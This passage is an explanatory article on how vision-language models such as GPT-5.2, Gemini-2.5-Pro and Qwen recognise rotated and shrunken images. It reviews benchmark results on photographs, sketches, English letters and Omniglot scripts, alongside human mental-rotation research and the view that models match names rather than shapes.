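# Vision-language models on rotated and resized images: photographs, sketches and unfamiliar scripts

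## How a vision-language model sees an image, and what rotation and scaling test

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read forms and answer questions about diagrams. Suppose someone shows a VLM a picture of a handwritten character from Glagolitic, an old Slavic script that few people can read today, and a second picture of the same character rotated by 40 degrees. They then ask whether the second picture is a rotated copy of the first. A person who has never seen Glagolitic can answer by comparing the strokes.

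In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.2 and four open Qwen models, all since surpassed by stronger models. They used characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts. To test rotation recognition, they showed the models pairs of images and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second image showed either the same character or a different one, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. To test scaling, they shrank the second image to between a tenth and nine tenths of its size and asked whether the two characters were the same. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised rotations far more reliably in photographs than in sketches or Omniglot characters.

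### From patches to an answer

A VLM typically has two main parts. The vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers. The language decoder takes those lists together with the question and produces the answer. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, describe this as the common design and add that researchers are still studying how the models combine visual and language information.

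The encoder is usually a vision transformer (ViT), which first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 patches. A learned matrix converts the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The next operation, self-attention, does not depend on the order of the tokens, so the encoder adds a position code to each one beforehand. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the position codes are also learned, with one list of numbers for each place in the grid.

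Self-attention then updates every token by mixing in information from the others, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. After many rounds, the token for a patch containing the end of a stroke can carry information about the whole character. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each token is a list of 3,584 numbers by the time it reaches the decoder.

The decoder receives the image tokens along with the words of the question and produces its answer one token at a time. When the model is given two pictures, the encoder usually processes each one separately, so the decoder has to compare them. Google and OpenAI have not published the designs of Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.2 in this much detail, so the description of those two models is based on common practice.

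### Invariance and equivariance

Two properties would help with the Glagolitic pair. Here $I$ is a picture, $t$ is a rotation or resizing, and $f$ is whatever the model computes from the picture.

Invariance means that the output stays the same however the picture is turned or resized:

$$f(t \cdot I) = f(I)$$

A model that outputs "dog" for a photograph of a dog, both upright and upside down, is invariant to that rotation for that photograph.

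Equivariance means that the output changes along with the picture, in a predictable way:

$$f(t \cdot I) = t' \cdot f(I)$$

Here $t'$ is the change in the output that corresponds to $t$. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Eq.Bot*, need this property for robot arms. If the whole scene on the table turns by 90 degrees, the arm's planned movement should turn by 90 degrees too. An invariant planner would reach for the place where the block used to be. (Invariance is the special case in which $t'$ does nothing.)

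Qiu and colleagues use "equivariance" a little more loosely, to mean a model's ability to recognise that two pictures have the same content and to identify the transformation between them. Their definition describes the model's answers, whereas the formula can describe any stage of the computation, including the encoder's internal numbers.

Rotating an image can change what it means. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and an arrow pointing left means something different from one pointing right. For this reason, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) argue in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* that exact invariance can be undesirable, and that a small rotation should produce only a small change in the numbers.

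A model could solve the Glagolitic pair through either property. If the encoder gave identical numbers for both pictures, a simple check for equality would be enough. The decoder could also work out that one picture is a rotated copy of the other if the numbers differed in an orderly way. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show which property is missing, and the encoder's output may have been good enough but the comparison went wrong.

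### Why a turned picture gives different numbers

A quarter turn is the easy case. Write $x_i$ for the pixels in patch $i$, $E$ for the learned matrix and $e_i$ for the position code, so that the token is

$$z_i = E(x_i) + e_i$$

The quarter turn moves the patch to a new place $j$ in the grid and turns the pixels inside it. The new token is $E(Px_i) + e_j$, where $P$ rearranges the pixels, so both terms change. Deng and colleagues show that for this change to be orderly, one fixed operation $Q$ would have to describe the effect of the turn on every possible patch and every position code, so that $EP = QE$ and $e_j = Qe_i$. Neither a shared matrix nor learned position codes enforce this.

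When a character is rotated by 40 degrees, the new patches no longer correspond one-to-one with the old ones, because the patch grid stays aligned with the frame while the character turns. A stroke that lay inside one patch may now cross three, and each new patch contains parts of several old ones, so relabelling the patches cannot recover the original set.

A quarter turn moves every pixel without losing any, but severe shrinking can remove the detail that distinguishes two characters, and no encoder could restore it. A character that fills the 224-pixel frame spans fourteen patches. At three tenths of that width it spans about four. At one tenth it is 22 pixels wide, less than two patches, and fine strokes may have merged or vanished.

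A ViT may still handle rotated pictures well, but its design doesn't guarantee this, so whatever tolerance a model has must come from its training data. People hold cameras roughly level, dogs stand on their feet and printers set letters upright, so a model's training set probably has far more upright examples than tilted ones. This is an assumption, though a fairly safe one. Qiu and colleagues start from a related hypothesis, that a VLM's behaviour under rotation depends on what its training images contained. Guitars appear in photographs leaning, lying down and slung across a player, while Glagolitic letters hardly appear at all.

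Santomauro and colleagues show that accuracy can fall sharply on rotated images when the training data contain none. They trained a small ViT, with four layers and the 14-by-14 grid described above, on 50,000 upright computer-drawn digits, then tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy was 66.3% at 15 degrees, 34.4% at 30 degrees and 12.0% at 45 degrees; guessing would score 10%. Some digits resemble others after a large rotation, but a reader would have little trouble with any digit at 15 degrees.

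In the same experiment, Santomauro and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in its position code, which they built from the similarities between patches. It scored 86.2% at 15 degrees and 31.5% at 45 degrees, so the standard code accounts for some of the lost accuracy, at least for digits. With small pictures of clothing, the new code helped at 15 degrees but hurt at 30, so it is hard to recommend as a general fix. The experiment is also an extreme case, because a VLM's training set is vastly larger and must include some tilted pictures. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how far any particular VLM's accuracy would fall.

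Engineers can build equivariance into the model. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) constructs ViTs that are equivariant to chosen sets of rotations and flips, including one with hexagonal patches that suits rotations in steps of 60 degrees. Early results suggest that this can improve recognition for a model of the same size. Deng and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and add a small network that estimates which way up the scene is and rotates it to a standard orientation. A second step then rotates the model's output back. Their main experiments cover only rotations in multiples of 90 degrees. The other common remedy is to add rotated copies to the training data, which teaches the model about those rotations but doesn't guarantee that it will handle others.

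### An older problem in image classifiers

Image models were sensitive to small changes before VLMs existed. Before ViTs became common, most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the picture. In principle, shifting the picture should therefore just shift the output. But the networks also discarded values between layers to save computation, and a shift of a pixel or so could change which values survived. Convolution offers no similar protection against rotation, even in principle, because a filter that picks out vertical edges does not pick out the same edges once they are horizontal. Santomauro and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Azulay and Weiss for the finding that these networks were surprisingly sensitive to small transformations of the image. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues review work showing that early classifiers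 also depended much more on texture than on shape, although shape is the cue that survives rotation and resizing. Later encoders such as CLIP, which learned from large collections of captioned images, made better use of shape.

### What "semantically sparse" means

A semantically sparse image has few cues to what it depicts. Qiu and colleagues order their images from rich to sparse. The richest are photographs and paintings of seven kinds of subject, including dogs, guitars and houses. These images have colour, texture and background. Cartoons have less of this detail, and line sketches have less still. The sparsest are Omniglot's characters, which are only strokes on a blank page.

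The term covers both how much detail a picture contains and how familiar it is, and the two can vary separately. A capital R in Times New Roman has no texture or background, just like a Glagolitic letter, but it has a name and appears many times in a model's training data. Qiu and colleagues included printed and handwritten English letters for this reason. If lack of detail alone caused the trouble, English letters should be about as hard as unfamiliar characters, whereas they should be easier if familiarity matters. Omniglot's 50 scripts also vary in familiarity, since they include Latin and Greek as well as Glagolitic, Tengwar (invented by Tolkien) and Braille.

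### How people compare turned shapes

Psychologists have studied how people do this task for more than fifty years. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing was of an unfamiliar object made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Participants pulled one lever if the two objects had the same shape and another if they did not. In the "different" pairs, the objects were mirror images of each other, so participants could not answer by spotting a feature that only one object had.

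Response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Participants made errors on only 3.2% of trials. They reported imagining one object turning until it lined up with the other, and the slope of the line implies that they turned it at roughly 60 degrees per second. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the flat drawing on the page.

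Letters and digits give a similar result with a different curve. In *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, Cooper and Shepard (1973) asked eight people whether a tilted character (G, J, R, 2, 5 or 7) was normal or mirror-reversed. Average response time went from about 500 milliseconds for upright characters to about 1,000 for upside-down ones. It rose slowly at small tilts and faster at larger ones, which Cooper and Shepard attributed to letters having a familiar upright position, unlike the cube figures. When they told participants the character and its angle beforehand, and gave them a full second to prepare for the angle, participants answered in about 400 milliseconds whatever the tilt.

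Researchers have disagreed about whether people really turn a picture in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival account by Just and Carpenter, who tracked participants' eyes and argued that larger angles take longer because people glance back and forth between the two drawings more often. That account fits Cooper and Shepard's experiment less well, because their participants judged one character at a time and could prepare before it appeared. On either account, people spend more time on larger angles and stay mostly accurate.

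Qiu and colleagues ran a small human test with their own material. Nine people judged 60 pairs from five scripts and made no mistakes, taking 2.28 seconds on average for Times New Roman and 2.91 for Malayalam. The task was easier than Shepard and Metzler's because the non-matching pairs showed different characters, so a single distinctive stroke could be enough to tell them apart. The result does show that the question is clear and that people can answer it correctly even when the script is unfamiliar.

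Budny and colleagues compared people with VLMs of the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 generation on pairs of letter-like shapes that either matched or were mirror images. The angles covered the full circle in steps of 10 degrees. As the angle grew, people slowed down and became slightly less accurate. The models lost much more accuracy, with a sharp drop beyond 75 degrees. Over angles up to 90 degrees, the models did worse where people took longer (a correlation of −0.88). Budny and colleagues conclude that VLMs lack the step-by-step visual processing that people fall back on when a comparison is hard. The correlation alone does not establish this, because any weakness that grows with angle would produce it, including an encoder trained on few tilted letters.

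## The central experiment: photographs, sketches and scripts compared

Qiu and colleagues varied how much there is to recognise in a picture while keeping the question about it the same. They released the pictures as a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that other researchers can reuse. In *SERGE (SEmantic Richness & Geometric Evaluation)*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) list four sources: Omniglot's 1,623 characters, 52 printed English letters, 52 handwritten English letters, and 800 pictures of animals, people and things in four styles. The July 2026 version of their paper reports how six main models did when the researchers rotated the second picture of a pair, shrank it or left it unchanged.

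### The pictures

Omniglot supplies most of the items. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum made the collection to study how people and machines learn a new concept from a single example (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019). They chose handwritten characters because these are far more complex than the artificial shapes of older psychology experiments, yet simple enough that a machine might see most of the structure people see. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026), a paper on measuring how similar scripts are, reports that twenty people drew each character and that each drawing is a black-and-white image of 105 by 105 pixels. It classes 15 of the 50 scripts as fictional or modern. Omniglot includes the alphabet from the television cartoon *Futurama*.

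SERGE has one item per character, so both pictures in a matching pair come from the same drawing. Turning the second picture back would line up its strokes with the first. Omniglot's usual task is harder in this respect, because it requires finding a different drawing of the same character.

The 800 pictures come from PACS, whose name stands for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built it to test whether a classifier that had learned from some styles of picture would work on another. Their full set has 9,991 images in seven categories: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. They treat photographs as the least abstract style and human sketches as the most abstract. SERGE takes 200 pictures in each style. (Qiu and colleagues' reference list credits a different PACS, a 2022 dataset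 by Yu and colleagues for testing physical common sense from sight and sound. The four styles and seven categories show that the pictures are from Li and colleagues' dataset.)

The PACS sketches, like the English letters, have little detail but familiar content. Each English set has only 52 letters, 26 capital and 26 lowercase, so each letter accounts for almost 2% of the score and one awkward shape can change it noticeably.

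### The pairs, the questions and the models

Qiu and colleagues used equal numbers of matching pairs, where the second image is a transformed copy of the first, and non-matching pairs, where it comes from a different character or picture.

The researchers rotated characters by nine angles, from 10 to 90 degrees in steps of 10. For the main PACS results they used 90, 180 and 270 degrees instead, because these rotations leave no empty wedges in a square frame. When a photograph turns by 40 degrees, its corners leave the frame and wedges appear, which they filled with white. The filling is invisible on a character's white page, but it is obvious around a photograph and might influence a model's answer. Because the photographs and the characters went through different rotations, the comparison between them is less clean.

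For scaling, they shrank the second image to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 of its original size and put it in a white frame as large as the first image. For the identity test, they left the second image unchanged, so a matching pair was the same image twice.

The wording differed between tests:

- For rotation, the model had to say whether rotating the first image would give the second, with Yes or No in curly brackets.
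- For scaling, the prompt began "Compare the two images and decide if they show the same character." It went on to tell the model to "ignore differences in scale, size, or resolution" and to answer YES or NO.
- For identical characters, the question was "Are these the same characters?", again with the answer in curly brackets.

The scaling prompt specifies which difference to disregard. The rotation prompt doesn't name an angle, and the model has to work out what a rotation would do. A model may therefore score better on scaling than on rotation because shrinking is easier to handle, or because the wording of the scaling prompt is easier.

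Four of the six main models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B. The final number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, are closed. OpenAI's page *GPT-5.2* already describes the model as a "previous frontier model".

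GPT-5.2 can write out reasoning before it answers, and users choose how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the default setting as "none", but Qiu and colleagues do not state which setting they used. They did examine reasoning that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote before answering, so any difference between the two closed models' scores may partly reflect that Gemini-2.5-Pro reasoned at length and GPT-5.2 did not. GPT-5.2 might also have scored higher with more reasoning.

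### How to read the scores

Qiu and colleagues report three numbers for each model and set of pictures. Recall is the share of matching pairs that the model calls matching. Specificity is the share of non-matching pairs that the model calls different. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and because the two kinds of pair are equally common, it is the average of the other two:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

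The average can conceal a great deal, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rotation result on Times New Roman letters makes clear. Fifty-two letters at nine angles make 468 matching pairs, with another 468 that do not match. The reported percentages correspond to the following answers:

| | Model answered yes | Model answered no | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 matching pairs | 10 | 458 | recall 2.1% |
| 468 non-matching pairs | 0 | 468 | specificity 100% |
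| All 936 pairs | 10 | 926 | accuracy 51.1% |

This model answered "no" to almost every question and had an accuracy of 51%. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%. Random guessing would have had a similar accuracy, but with recall and specificity of about 50% each.

However, all ten of its "yes" answers were correct. If it had said yes to ten pairs at random, all ten would have been matching pairs only about once in a thousand attempts. The model seems to have detected something about the rotation in a few cases, but far too little to be useful.

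Comparing recall with the rate of false yeses (100% minus specificity) is a quick way to check any row. The two rates will be about the same if a model's answers are unrelated to the pictures. When both are high or both are low, the model favours one answer, and its accuracy will stay near 50% either way.

### Rotation

The next table gives the rotation results for the two closed models and for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the open model that did best on photographs.

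| Model | Pictures | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Photographs | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | PACS sketches | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Omniglot | 70.2% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Photographs | 85.3% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | PACS sketches | 73.2% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Omniglot | 55.1% | 98.7% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Photographs | 55.3% | 100.0% | 77.7% |
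| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | PACS sketches | 14.5% | 100.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Omniglot | 13.6% | 94.7% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.2 missed 6 of 600 rotated photographs, 91 of 600 rotated sketches and about three in ten rotated characters. Its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on sketches than on photographs, and 24 points lower on Omniglot than on photographs. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the differences were 6 and 16 points.

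The two strongest models had much less trouble with sketches than with scripts. Qiu and colleagues often mention the two together as cases where performance degrades, but 92% accuracy on sketch pairs is a much smaller problem than 76% on character pairs. The different angles do not explain this gap, because both models still scored above 90% on sketches in a supplementary test of PACS that included the smaller angles.

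Qwen2.5-VL-32B, by contrast, lost 20 points between photographs and sketches and only 3 more on Omniglot, although there was little room for a further drop, since 57% is already close to the score for always answering "no". Its recall was almost the same on sketches and characters. Like the other five models, it could name the objects in nearly all the sketches, so its lower score on sketches was not due to a failure to recognize what they showed.

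The two closed models also made different mistakes on Omniglot, though their accuracies are only about one point apart. Gemini-2.5-Pro rarely accepted a different character as a match, and nearly all its errors were rejections of rotated copies. GPT-5.2 recognised more of the rotated copies but also accepted 19% of the pairs that showed different characters. In a search for duplicates among unfamiliar characters, GPT-5.2 would therefore return many false matches, and Gemini-2.5-Pro would miss nearly half of the real ones.

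Qiu and colleagues place paintings and cartoons between photographs and sketches, but accuracy does not fall steadily in that order. Gemini-2.5-Pro did slightly better on paintings (94.2%) than on photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse on paintings (63.5%) than on cartoons (70.1%), even though paintings have more colour and texture. All three models in the table were least accurate on sketches, so a gap between sketches and the other three styles is better supported than a steady decline as pictures lose detail.

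The remaining Qwen models add little to this comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised fewer than 1% of the rotated copies in every PACS style, including photographs. Because it answered no to almost all of them, its scores cannot show which pictures are harder for it. Qwen3-VL-30B recognised 29% of rotated photographs, 6% of sketches and 14% of Omniglot characters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 19% of photographs but only 0.5% of paintings, which again does not fit the ordering.

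### English letters under rotation

If familiarity is what helps, models should recognise a rotated R more reliably than a rotated Glagolitic letter. The rotation accuracies bear this out only in part:

| Model | Times New Roman | Handwritten English | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.3% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.3% | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.7% | 62.5% | 54.2% |
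| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.8% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.1% | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.1% | 50.0% | 51.0% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B did clearly better on printed English than on Omniglot, while GPT-5.2 did about equally well on both. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse on handwritten English than on Omniglot, even though they had probably seldom seen Omniglot's characters. The gap for Gemini-2.5-Pro was more than eight points.

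GPT-5.2 also made a different mix of errors on print than on Omniglot, though its accuracy was similar on both. Its recall was 53% and its specificity 95% on Times New Roman, compared with 70% and 81% on Omniglot. It answered yes more often when the characters were unfamiliar, which raised recall and lowered specificity by similar amounts.

Qiu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each accuracy, which they calculated by resampling their results 10,000 times (bootstrapping). Gemini-2.5-Pro's interval runs from 87.2% to 91.2% on Times New Roman and from 76.4% to 77.4% on Omniglot, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of pairs. The widths of the intervals match what treating every pair as independent would give. But the 468 matching pairs of English letters come from only 52 letters, each used nine times, and a model that gets a letter wrong at 40 degrees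 will probably get it wrong at 50 too. The uncertainty for the English sets is therefore larger than the intervals suggest. This is not enough to account for Gemini-2.5-Pro's twelve-point gap, but it makes GPT-5.2's smaller difference between the two English sets less certain.

### Larger models and other families

Larger Qwen models did somewhat better overall. In a supplementary run with Qwen2.5-VL at three sizes, recall on rotated Omniglot characters was 2% for the 7B model, 14% for the 32B model and 18% for the 72B model. On rotated handwritten English letters, however, the 32B model did better than the 72B model, recognising 27% compared with 14%.

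Qiu and colleagues also ran two open models from other makers. Molmo2-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, tended to answer no, like the Qwen models, with recall of 5% on Times New Roman and 41% on Omniglot. InternVL3.5-8B, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tended to answer yes, accepting all the rotated Times New Roman letters and 84% of the non-matching ones. Both had higher rotation accuracy on Omniglot than on printed English (69% against 52% for Molmo2-8B, and 65% against 58% for InternVL3.5-8B). These results support the claim that poor rotation recognition extends beyond Qwen, but count against the idea that unfamiliar scripts are always harder.

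### Scaling

With shrunken characters the advantage of familiar letters is much clearer. The last three columns break down the Omniglot results.

| Model | Times New Roman accuracy | Handwritten English accuracy | Omniglot accuracy | Omniglot recall | Omniglot specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8% | 98.1% | 79.7% | 66.2% | 93.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.5% | 96.6% | 82.6% | 75.0% | 90.1% |
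| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.8% | 96.8% | 77.4% | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 99.8% | 95.4% | 74.2% | 80.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100.0% | 97.6% | 76.1% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.8% | 97.6% | 77.0% | 58.6% | 95.4% |

All six models scored above 95% on both sets of English letters and between 74% and 83% on Omniglot. Their scores were also much closer together than on rotation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which hardly ever recognised a rotated character, came within three points of GPT-5.2 here. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the lowest Omniglot accuracy but the highest recall, because it accepted more pairs as matches, including almost a third of those that showed different characters.

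Results also varied widely between the 50 scripts, which the averages do not show. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 71% of the shrunken Greek letters but only 4% of the Braille characters, while rejecting nearly all the non-matching pairs in both scripts. Familiarity could explain the difference, since Greek is common in mathematics and on the web. But Braille is also unusual in being made of separate dots, and comparing two scripts is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

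Perhaps unfamiliar scripts simply have more intricate characters. To check, Qiu and colleagues calculated each character's perimetric complexity, which is the square of its total outline length $P$ divided by its inked area $A$:

$$C = \frac{P^2}{A}$$

Doubling a character's size doubles $P$ and quadruples $A$, so $C$ stays the same. Rotating the character doesn't change $C$ either. A solid square has a complexity of 16, while a long thin stroke scores much higher because it has a lot of edge for little ink. Across scripts, the correlation between average complexity and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scaling accuracy was −0.18, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. More complex scripts were only slightly harder for that model, so complexity explains little of the difference. The measure does not capture how similar the characters within a script are to one another, which could matter more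 when a model has to tell them apart.

Lost detail may also cause errors at the smallest size, one tenth, where a 105-pixel Omniglot image is only about 10 pixels across. Someone who knows the English alphabet can often identify a blurred letter because there are few candidates, but an unfamiliar character may differ from a similar one only by a stroke that has been lost. Some errors at this size may therefore be unavoidable. Lost detail cannot explain the whole result, because both Qwen2.5 models did worse on Omniglot than on English letters at every scale, including nine tenths, where almost no detail is lost.

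Scaling hardly reduced accuracy on the PACS sketches. Gemini-2.5-Pro was close to perfect on all four PACS styles, including sketches. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 92.9% of the scaled sketch pairs correctly, with recall of 86.6% and specificity of 99.3%, compared with 77.4% accuracy on Omniglot. A sketch of a guitar has little more colour or texture than a Tengwar letter, so a lack of detail cannot alone explain why scaled characters are difficult. The sketches may be easier for these models to match across sizes because they show recognisable objects, or just because their outlines are larger and more distinctive.

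### Identical pictures

The identity test measures whether a model can match two characters when no transformation is involved. All six models answered every Times New Roman pair correctly. On handwritten English, Qwen3-VL-8B made no mistakes and the other five made one mistake each, accepting one of the 52 non-matching pairs. On Omniglot, five of the six scored between 96.7% and 99.7%. These five can evidently see unfamiliar characters well enough to match exact copies, so their much lower scores after rotation or scaling are at least partly due to the change in the image or the change in the question.

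Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the exception. It recognised only 62.8% of identical Omniglot pairs as the same character, with specificity of 99.9% and accuracy of 81.3%.

This model's recall was 61.8% when the second character was shrunk and 62.8% when the two characters were identical. The prompts differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but shrinking the character apparently made almost no difference, and the model's low recall in the scaling test reflects a difficulty with matching Omniglot characters that was there already. Shrinking did lower the other models' recall. GPT-5.2's fell from 100% on identical characters to 66% on shrunken ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 100% to 55%.

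Reliance on memorised scripts, to which Qiu and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failure, is unlikely to be the full explanation. In their tests on identical PACS pictures, the model recognised 84.5% of identical sketches, 53.5% of identical cartoons and only 7% of identical photographs, while the other five models were at or near 100% in every style. Memorised scripts have no bearing on photographs of dogs and houses, and the richer pictures should have helped. The model also accepted more photographs as rotated copies (18.8%) than as identical ones. A strong tendency to answer no, which varied with the wording and the kind of picture, would fit these results better than any explanation based on familiarity.

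### People on the rotation test

In Qiu and colleagues' human test, nine people answered the same rotation question as the models, with angles drawn evenly from the same nine values, and made no mistakes. Their 60 pairs covered Times New Roman, Malayalam, and handwritten English, Greek and Armenian. The last three took an average of 2.46, 2.70 and 2.78 seconds respectively. Times varied by more than a second around each average, so the extra half-second or so for the less familiar scripts is at best weak evidence that they take longer to judge.

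The test used only 60 pairs, about twelve per script. A perfect score on 60 independent judgements is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. If each of the nine people judged all 60 pairs, there were 540 judgements and the likely error rate is lower, though repeated judgements of the same pairs tell us less than judgements of new pairs would. Even 5% is well below Gemini-2.5-Pro's error rates of 23% on Omniglot and 11% on printed English. The sample is therefore large enough to show that people outperform these models on ordinary rotated letters, but too small to show whether people find some scripts slightly harder than others.

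The choice of scripts is a more serious limit. The human test left out Braille and Tengwar, as well as sketches and photographs. It also did not test scaling, so there is no human score for characters at a tenth of their size. Results on Omniglot's usual task give some evidence that people can handle a wider range of its characters. Lake and colleagues report a 4.5% error rate when people had to find a new character among 20 drawings from the same alphabet. They regard that figure as an upper limit because participants answered quickly and were not rewarded for accuracy. The characters were not rotated, but participants had to match different drawings of the same character.

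## The view that models match names instead of comparing shapes

All six models in Qiu and colleagues' main tests matched shrunken English letters almost perfectly and shrunken Omniglot characters much less well. One possible reason is that they matched the English letters by name instead of comparing their shapes. A model that identifies both the large character and the small one as an R only has to compare two names, whatever the difference in size. It can't do this with a Glagolitic letter it has no name for.

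Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *VLMs Need Words*. They argue that a VLM turns images into words wherever it can and then does the comparison in words. A semantic anchor is the name or familiar concept that makes this possible. Without one, they argue, the model still describes the picture, but vaguely or wrongly. Qiu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the models they tested.

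If this view is right, models should do better with nameable things than with unnameable ones that are equally hard to see. They should also wrongly accept two different things as a match because both have the same name. There is a good deal of evidence on the first prediction but very little on the second.

### Naming an object and recognising its rotation

Qiu and colleagues gave the models pairs of PACS pictures and asked two questions besides the one about rotation. They asked the models to name the main object from the seven PACS categories, and they asked whether the object in the images was, for example, a dog. The table compares the naming results with recall on rotated copies.

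| Model | Photographs named | Rotated photographs recognised | Sketches named | Rotated sketches recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.0% | 94.5% | 84.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 85.3% | 97.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 55.3% | 96.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 29.2% | 96.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 18.8% | 94.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 0.8% |

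All six models also did well on the yes-or-no question about the object, scoring at least 98% on photographs and between 86% and 96% on sketches.

Qiu and colleagues take the difference between naming and rotation-recognition scores as a sign that the models use object recognition as a shortcut. The scores show that a model can identify what a picture contains and still fail to recognise the picture after a rotation. They are weaker evidence for a shortcut, because the naming question didn't require a model to compare the two pictures. Both pictures in a naming pair showed the same object, and the first was in its original orientation, so a model could have answered from the first picture alone. The near-perfect naming scores therefore don't establish that these models can name the object from the rotated copy alone.

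### Familiar and unfamiliar scripts

Scaled characters give the view better support. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall was far higher on Greek than on Braille, and the two open models from other makers show a similar difference between English and Omniglot. InternVL3.5-8B's recall was 96% on shrunken Times New Roman letters, 65% on handwritten English letters and 29% on Omniglot characters, and it rejected more than 99% of the non-matching pairs in all three sets. Molmo2-8B's recall on the same three sets was 51%, 48% and 13%.

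However, familiarity with a script could help a model even if it doesn't use names. A model that has seen millions of printed Rs may have learned to represent that shape more precisely than a rare one, and it would then match Rs better by comparing shapes alone. Results on scripts alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A script's familiarity is a poor guide to how well models handle it under rotation. In their introduction, Qiu and colleagues name Grantha, a historical script of southern India, as an example of an unfamiliar script on which models do badly. But when they chose scripts to represent high, medium and low performance on rotation, they put Grantha in the top group with Malayalam, which tens of millions of people read. They put Anglo-Saxon runes, several of which look like Latin capitals, in the bottom group with Braille.

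The two closed models also differed in which scripts they recognised poorly. With the ordinary rotation question, GPT-5.2 recognised 16 of 47 Malayalam characters and only 2 of 26 Braille characters, while Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 18 and 13 of the same sets. The samples are small, but there is no sign that Braille was the harder script for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Qiu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote before answering. Given a printed C and a copy rotated by 90 degrees, it first identified the letter and then checked the rotation. Given a character from Gujarati, an Indian script, it described the strokes and their arrangement. They observed the same with several other unfamiliar scripts but do not report how often it happened. Written reasoning also may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Even if it does, the model still checked the rotation after naming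 the C, so the name did not replace the comparison.

### Parts, shapes and faces with and without names

Shahgir and colleagues designed their experiments around names. They tested open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Google Gemma 3 families, all small by current standards. For each question, the model saw two pictures. The first had a point or object marked "REF", and the second had four marked A to D, one of which matched the one marked "REF". Guessing would score 25%.

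In the first experiment, the marks were on parts of real objects in photographs. Shahgir and colleagues sorted the parts by hand into a named group, such as pedals, seats and handlebars, and an unnamed group, such as the junction between a bicycle's handlebars and its stem. This gave 11,362 questions about named parts and 11,792 about unnamed ones. The sorting involves some judgement, since a bicycle mechanic has names for many of the "unnamed" parts.

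The second experiment used drawn shapes, which let the researchers control size and keep every shape fully visible. The known set contained ten common shapes, including a square, a circle and a star. For the unknown set, a program made each squiggle by drawing a smooth curve through random points.

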